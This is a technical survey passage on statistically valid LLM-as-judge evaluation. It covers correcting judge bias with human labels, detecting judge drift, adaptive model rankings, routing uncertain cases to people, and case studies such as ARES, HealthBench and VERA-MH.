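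### Ranking models when the comparisons aren't random

Sites that rank many models, such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), choose which comparisons to show people. Arena can show new or closely ranked models more often, and the choice depends on earlier votes. The human labels are then not the random sample that PPI++ requires. For example, if a model does unusually well against one opponent, showing that pair more often will raise the model's score even though nobody's preferences have changed.

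Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose PP-Rank in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. An LLM judge predicts the preferred answer for every pair of models on a large set of prompts. Human votes then correct the judge's errors. As in active sampling, PP-Rank weights each vote in inverse proportion to the pair's chance of selection, but these chances change as votes arrive. PP-Rank also adjusts how much it relies on the judge.

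The researchers tested it on ten models with 10,000 simulated votes. In the most selective setting, the site chose from the five leading models 90% of the time and picked a pair at random otherwise. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true difference between two models' scores, for the pair where this happened least often.

| Method | Selective choice of pairs | Nearly even choice of pairs |
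|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 0% | 86% |
| Votes alone, unweighted | 40% | 88% |
| Votes alone, weighted | 88% | 88% |
| PP-Rank | 88% | 87% |

Weighting the votes made the intervals valid, and adding the judge's predictions made them narrower. Compared with weighted votes alone in the selective setting, PP-Rank produced intervals that were 19% narrower and recovered the exact order of the ten models in 36% of trials, up from 29%. A reward model, which scores answers automatically, simulated the human votes. Real voters may be harder for the judge to predict, so the gain could be smaller with them.

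Narrower intervals matter because the rankings are often very uncertain. A model's rank set lists every position that the data can't rule out for it. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's rank set ran from 1 to 29, and the top five models' rank sets contained 27 positions on average.

Even when the judge seems reliable, a site has to keep asking people about every pair to estimate each pair's win rate with the usual precision. Sargent and colleagues prove that no well-behaved method can reach that precision if the probability of showing a pair falls towards zero, because too few votes remain to correct the judge. A good judge still lets the site show expensive pairs less often. In a second simulation, at about the same precision, PP-Rank cut the cost of running the models by 53% with a judge that knew the true preference probabilities, 14% with a mediocre one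 and 0.2% with an uninformative one.

### When the judge itself changes

A company can update the model behind a judge without telling its users. If average scores then fall, the evaluated product may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) separates these two causes by having the current judge regularly regrade outputs from a fixed set that people have already labelled. The outputs and labels don't change, so a lasting shift in the judge's scores relative to the labels must come from the judge.

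The monitoring program keeps a running measure of the evidence for a change, designed so that checking it after every output doesn't increase the risk of a false alarm. Repeating an ordinary significance test does increase that risk. When Li ran one after every new score, it raised a false alarm in 67% to 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

The experiments used existing datasets of chatbot answers and summaries, and the judge changed after 300 of 1,200 outputs. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most scores slightly, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a fixed set of 200 labelled outputs, and one of them regraded for every five new outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 labelled outputs and one regraded for every 20 new outputs, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each. Even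 with the larger set and more frequent regrading, detection took about 500 outputs.

A stricter grading prompt was a harder test, because it lowered the scores and made the product look worse. The method correctly reported that the judge had changed in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. After the product alarm, it waited up to 300 outputs for a second alarm from the fixed set. In half of these runs the product had also become worse, but the method reports only the judge change when both alarms go off. The evaluator then still has to recalibrate the judge and check the product again.

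Recalibrating requires new human labels unless only the judge has changed. In that case, the new judge can grade the outputs that people have already labelled.

| What has changed | Can the evaluator keep using the old labels? |
|---|---|
| The judge or its prompt | Yes, once the new judge has graded the labelled outputs |
| Only the share of good outputs | Yes with Rogan–Gladen; PPI and PPI++ need a new random sample |
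| The evaluated model | Only if the judge's error rates are the same, and checking this takes new labels |
| The task | Not safely; people should label a sample from the new task |
| What people count as good | No; people have to label the outputs again |

The last row applies to the fixed set too. If a company changes its refund policy, a judge that follows the new policy will seem to have drifted because the labels still reflect the old one. Li recommends refreshing the set periodically for this reason. The fixed set can also miss a problem when the evaluated model changes. The set contains outputs from older models, so the judge may grade those as accurately as before while making more mistakes on outputs from newer models, as the fine-tuned judges did. Detecting this requires fresh labels on a random sample of current outputs.

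## How do working evaluation pipelines combine people, evidence and judges?

Suppose a company wants to know how often its support chatbot gives customers an acceptable answer. It has 10,000 answers from last month, a handbook of company policies, and enough money for support specialists to label 500 answers. The methods from the earlier sections fit together in this order:

1. Define the quantity to estimate, here the share of last month's answers that a support specialist would accept. This settles who should label and which answers the sample has to represent.
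2. Draw the answers to label at random, and divide them into sets for tuning, choosing and correction before anyone reads them. Specialists label them without seeing a judge's verdict. If there is only one specialist, Chrome for Developers suggests having that person relabel a random 10% a week later to check that the standard is stable.
3. Give the judge the handbook, and reference answers for common questions.
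4. Tune several candidate judges on the tuning set and pick one using the choosing set.
5. Freeze the judge. The company records the model version, prompt, examples, handbook edition and search settings, because changing any of them can change the judge's error rates.
6. Have the frozen judge grade all 10,000 answers, including those in the correction set.
7. Correct the average with the correction set.
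8. Report the raw and corrected scores, the interval and the judge's error rates.
9. Label a new random sample on a schedule, and whenever the judge, the chatbot or the policies change.

The developer gives the judge its evidence before tuning to avoid using labels to fix mistakes that the handbook would have prevented. They then freeze the judge before correction because the correction measures that particular judge's errors. If they later improve the prompt, they can reuse the old labels to correct the new judge only if those labels weren't used to make the improvement.

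The Chrome for Developers guide covers many of these steps and advises realigning a judge when its underlying model or the product's features change. But it has no step for correcting the average, so a team that followed it would still report a raw score. Another reason to relabel, according to Fisch and colleagues, is that a judge can stop being a good measure once developers tune their models to score well on it.

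### Dividing 500 labels

One reasonable split is 150 labels for tuning, 50 for choosing a judge and 300 for the correction. Fifty labels can be enough to identify a bad judge, but they are too few to tell which of two good judges is better. If 25 of the answers are acceptable and 25 are unacceptable, the standard error of the measured J is about 0.11 for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

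Using labels for tuning leaves fewer for the correction. The table shows the effect of this loss, assuming that half the answers are good, the untuned judge has the error rates just given, and the judge grades so many answers that the test set adds no noticeable error.

| Plan | Labels for correction | ρ² | Standard error of PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 500 | – | 0.022 |
| Untuned judge | 500 | 0.375 | 0.018 |
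| Tuned judge, no improvement | 300 | 0.375 | 0.023 |
| Tuned judge, specificity raised to 0.9 | 300 | 0.64 | 0.017 |

Even a large increase in specificity, from 0.7 to 0.9, would gain almost nothing in a single evaluation over correcting the untuned judge with all 500 labels. Using 200 labels for tuning becomes worthwhile if the company acts on individual verdicts or reuses the judge, because next month's evaluation needs a new correction set but no new tuning. Tuning matters more for the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Lee and colleagues show needs a much larger calibration set when the judge is close to chance.

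*Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (Ye, Zhao and Wang, 2025) studies the same trade-off for a model that is first fine-tuned and then corrected with PPI. Labels have diminishing returns in both steps. If 350 labels remain for correction, moving another 50 into tuning shrinks the correction set by 14%, so this helps only if it lowers the variance of the model's errors by more than 14%. The method estimates how quickly that variance falls as tuning data grows, then uses the estimate to calculate the best split. In a test on wine ratings, it matched the accuracy of using human ratings alone with 48% to 54% fewer labels. When labels were very scarce, prompting the model and using the labels for correction worked better than fine-tuning.

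Ye and colleagues also fine-tune the model to minimise the variance of its errors, rather than the average squared error that standard training minimises. Average squared error penalises a model for rating everything half a point too low, but PPI removes a constant error like that anyway. It can't remove errors that vary from one output to the next. The change lowered the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42%.

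### Why the correction needs its own labels

Suppose the developer skips the correction set and reuses the 150 tuning labels. People accept 75 of the labeled answers. After the developer rewrites the prompt many times, the judge passes 78 of them, with only six wrong passes and three wrong failures. On new answers, it passes 60% when the true pass rate is 50%.

PPI with the tuning labels subtracts only 2 points and gives 58%, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 62%. The judge makes unusually few mistakes on the answers that shaped its prompt, which biases the estimate and makes the interval too narrow, so the interval excludes the true rate.

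*MEC* (2026), a statistics paper, calls this reuse "double-dipping". Cross-fitting avoids it without setting any labels aside. To use the version in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), the evaluator could divide all 500 labels into ten groups of 50 and train ten judges, each on nine of the groups. Each labelled answer gets its score from the one judge that didn't train on it, and the evaluator uses these scores to measure the bias. All ten judges score the unlabelled answers, and the evaluator averages their scores before subtracting the bias.

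Cross-fitting uses every label for both training and correction. When Zrnic and Candès estimated deforestation in the Amazon from satellite images, it gave narrower and more stable confidence intervals than splitting the labels between the two tasks or using only the labels. But it requires ten rounds of training and ten verdicts on every unlabelled answer.

Cross-fitting also works only if the tuning is automatic. A developer who rewrites prompts by hand can't forget the labels from one round before starting the next, so a hand-tuned judge needs a separate correction set.

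### Sending uncertain cases to people

A corrected average doesn't show which answers are wrong. If the company wants to contact customers who received bad advice, it needs reliable verdicts on individual answers. It could accept the judge's high-confidence verdicts and send the other answers to people.

A judge's confidence is only useful with a sensible threshold, and *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set one from human labels. Each judge compares two answers, usually five times, and each time the prompt includes a few example preferences that stand in for a different annotator. The judge's confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning answer, so confidence drops when the simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4, this method halved the gap between stated confidence and actual agreement with people.

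To set the threshold, the evaluator picks a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and starts from a very high level of confidence. Suppose 200 of 500 labelled comparisons have a confidence of at least 0.9, and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. Allowing for sampling error, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 8.8% (a one-sided 90% bound), which is still below 10%. The evaluator then tries 0.8, though in practice the steps are smaller. Now 300 comparisons qualify and the judge disagrees on 27, or 9%, but the bound is 11.5%, so the threshold stays at 0.9.

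If the labelled comparisons are a random sample of the kind the judge will grade, the procedure guarantees, with at least 90% probability, that the judge will agree with people on at least 90% of the comparisons it keeps. The guarantee depends on the allowance for sampling error. When Jung and colleagues used the observed disagreement without it, GPT-4 met a 90% agreement target on summaries in only 47.5% of trials.

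One pipeline used about 500 human labels and three judges in sequence. Mistral 7B graded first, GPT-3.5 graded the comparisons on which Mistral 7B had low confidence, and GPT-4 Turbo graded those that remained.

| Comparisons | Target agreement | Share the judges kept | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
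| Chatbot Arena, one simulated annotator | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

When GPT-4 graded every Chatbot Arena comparison, it agreed with people on 77.8% of them, so it had to drop some to reach even the 80% target. Current judges would probably keep more comparisons than these models from 2024 and earlier did, but some comparisons will stay uncertain because people disagree about them. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on the comparisons the judges kept, compared with 82% on those they dropped.

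In these experiments, uncertain cases went only to stronger models, and comparisons that were still uncertain after GPT-4 judged them received no verdict. At the 85% target, an evaluator who wanted a verdict on every comparison would have to send 37% of the Chatbot Arena data to people.

### Why the kept cases need labels too

The cases a judge decides itself, instead of passing to people, are not a random sample, so their average can be misleading. Suppose the judge decides 630 of 1,000 answers and passes 80% of them, while people accept 40% of the other 370. Including people's verdicts lowers the reported pass rate from 80% to about 65%.

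Even 65% may be too high, because an agreement target of 85% allows the judge to be wrong on 15% of the answers it keeps. If every mistake were a wrong pass, the overall figure would be about 9 points too high.

People can correct for this by also labeling a random sample of the kept answers. If the judge wrongly passed 12 of 100 sampled answers and wrongly failed 2, its pass rate on the kept answers is about 10 points too high. Lowering that rate to 70% gives an overall rate of 59%, and the correction has a standard error of about 2 points.

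Averaging only the cases that people reviewed would be biased too. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which the true quality of cases is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the judge scores each one perfectly. If people review every case that scores above 0.5 and a tenth of the others, the reviewed cases average 0.70 instead of the true average of 0.50.

Weighting each case by its chance of review removes this bias, as in the active sampling described earlier. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) sets those chances by predicting the model's error from its stated confidence, and updates the predictions as labels arrive. The estimate stays unbiased in large samples even if the stated confidence is misleading.

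Labels on difficult cases also distort the judge's measured accuracy. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested a scorer that used fixed rules for clear responses and sent ambiguous ones to an LLM judge. The scorer looked for unsupported claims about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The reference labels came from another language model, so the results don't measure agreement with people. The scorer's F1 score was 0.67 on a sample with many difficult responses and responses sent to the judge, but 0.92 on a balanced sample.

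The balanced sample still hid a difference in error rates between prompts. Crayton's scorer wrongly flagged 3% of acceptable responses under one prompt and 33% under another, although the samples for each prompt were small. In a larger set of matched responses, expressing certainty to a model raised its rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels. Comparing two prompts therefore requires a random labelled sample from each, just as comparing two models does.

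### ARES and retrieval systems

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) describes an early pipeline that combines evidence, tuning and correction to evaluate retrieval systems. A language model first writes questions and answers based on the evaluator's own documents. Three small judges are then trained on these examples, along with wrong answers and unrelated passages. They grade whether the passage is relevant to the question, whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and whether the answer addresses the question. People label at least 150 examples, and PPI uses these labels to correct the judges' averages.

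The main test used nine artificial systems with known success rates from 70% to 90%, spaced 2.5 points apart. With 300 labels, ARES ranked them more accurately than an evaluator with 150 labels per system and no judge. Its Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.08 higher on average.

ARES used 78% fewer labels in this comparison, but only because all nine systems shared the same 300 labels. The researchers had assembled the systems from the same pool of right and wrong examples, so the judges' error rates should have been nearly the same for each. Sharing labels can fail badly when error rates differ, as Fiedler's results in the last section show. However, ARES also did well on real retrieval systems, and its 95% intervals contained the true scores more than 95% of the time.

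The researchers also tested ARES on answers that people had checked for faithfulness to their sources. With 200 labels, it estimated the share of faithful answers in two datasets to within 2.4 points. But an estimate from 200 labels alone would have a standard error of 2.5 to 3.5 points, so this result doesn't show that the judge helped. On one of the datasets, the judge was right only 62.5% of the time.

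In ARES, the judges base their verdicts on the passages, and human labels are used to correct the averages of those verdicts. ARES also uses the same labels to decide when to stop training the judges. This reuse probably causes little bias, because choosing a stopping point gives the judges much less information about the labels than training on them would, but a separate set of labels for the correction would remove the doubt. The judges also depend on their training data. Those trained on English questions ranked systems poorly in other languages (a tau of 0.33) and on code (0.28).

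### HealthBench and health advice

HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, uses people's knowledge mainly to write the scoring guide. Physicians wrote criteria for each of its 5,000 health conversations, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. One criterion gives 7 points for saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

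OpenAI compared its GPT-4.1 grader with 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 records and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 of these and found a similar figure, 0.707. The physicians scored 0.681 against one another, so by this measure GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports a less favourable result from only 52 cases, where its graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians and the physicians scored 0.728 against one another.

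The physician verdicts cover only 34 consensus criteria, which are general requirements shared by many conversations. Most of the score comes from other criteria. When Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation.

The two kinds of criteria also had very different pass rates. For accuracy and completeness, GPT-4.1 graded the overviews as meeting 91% of the consensus criteria but only 43% of the specific ones. A judge's bias depends on the true pass rate, so its bias could differ between the two kinds even if its error rates were the same. HealthBench specifies what the grader looks for, but its scoring doesn't correct the grader's average. Landesberg and Narayan used the same physician verdicts to rescale two other judges' scores, so correction is possible for the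 consensus criteria.

Agnoli and colleagues did correct the score of a second judge, a small open model called HallOumi. It classified 47.1% of 12,175 statements from the overviews as supported by the cited pages. Two people labelled 100 statements, and HallOumi had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.91 against their labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% interval of 45.3% to 68.6%.

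People judged 67 of the 100 statements to be supported. If those statements were a random sample, the labels alone would give an interval of about 58% to 76%, which is narrower than the corrected interval. PPI++ would give a still narrower interval of 56% to 70%, with an estimate of about 63%. If the statements were not a random sample, Rogan–Gladen would be the right choice, provided that HallOumi's error rates were the same on the other statements. The two people labelled different statements, so the study can't show whether they applied the same standard.

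### Safety evaluations in mental health

VERA-MH, a safety evaluation from the mental health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. A language model plays the user, and a judge grades the conversation on five aspects, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked the judge against three clinicians, who independently rated each of 90 conversations without knowing which chatbot was responding. The judge used the same form and instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between GPT-4o and the clinicians' consensus. Three other judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82 against the consensus.

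For a safety test, missed dangers matter more than overall agreement. The four judges missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus classed as high potential for harm.

Overall, GPT-4o's ratings were too harsh as often as they were too lenient (6.6% each), but the errors didn't balance on individual aspects. On whether the chatbot guided the user to human care, 13.3% of ratings were too harsh and 5.3% too lenient. On whether the chatbot respected the limits of its role as an AI, 15.8% were too lenient and 11.8% too harsh. An average over all five aspects could therefore be about right even if the scores for single aspects were biased.

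Agreement also depended on the chatbot. As a judge, GPT-4o had an alpha with the consensus of 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3, and the 95% intervals didn't overlap. Other judges showed a similar pattern, and the clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o, so the difference may not be due to self-preference. Error rates measured on one chatbot may therefore not apply to another. Bentley and colleagues use the clinicians' ratings to validate the judge but don't correct its scores.

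The study also examined whether the simulated users resembled real ones. Clinicians typically found the simulated users' communication only "somewhat realistic". The users' openness about suicidal thoughts matched their instructions in just 36.5% of ratings. Correcting the judge can't fix these problems, because the clinicians and the judge read the same simulated conversations.

Agreement was more uneven in an evaluation of responses to users with signs of psychosis. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) measured agreement with the human consensus and reports a kappa of 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

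In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians judged the same 50 responses. One accepted 52% and the other 70%, with a kappa of 0.47 between them. GPT-5.5 had a kappa of only 0.26 with the stricter clinician and passed 17 responses that clinician had rejected. Requiring four judges to approve unanimously raised kappa to 0.56 and roughly halved the wrong passes. But scores corrected towards each clinician would still differ by about 18 points, so the evaluator has to choose whose standard to use before labelling starts.
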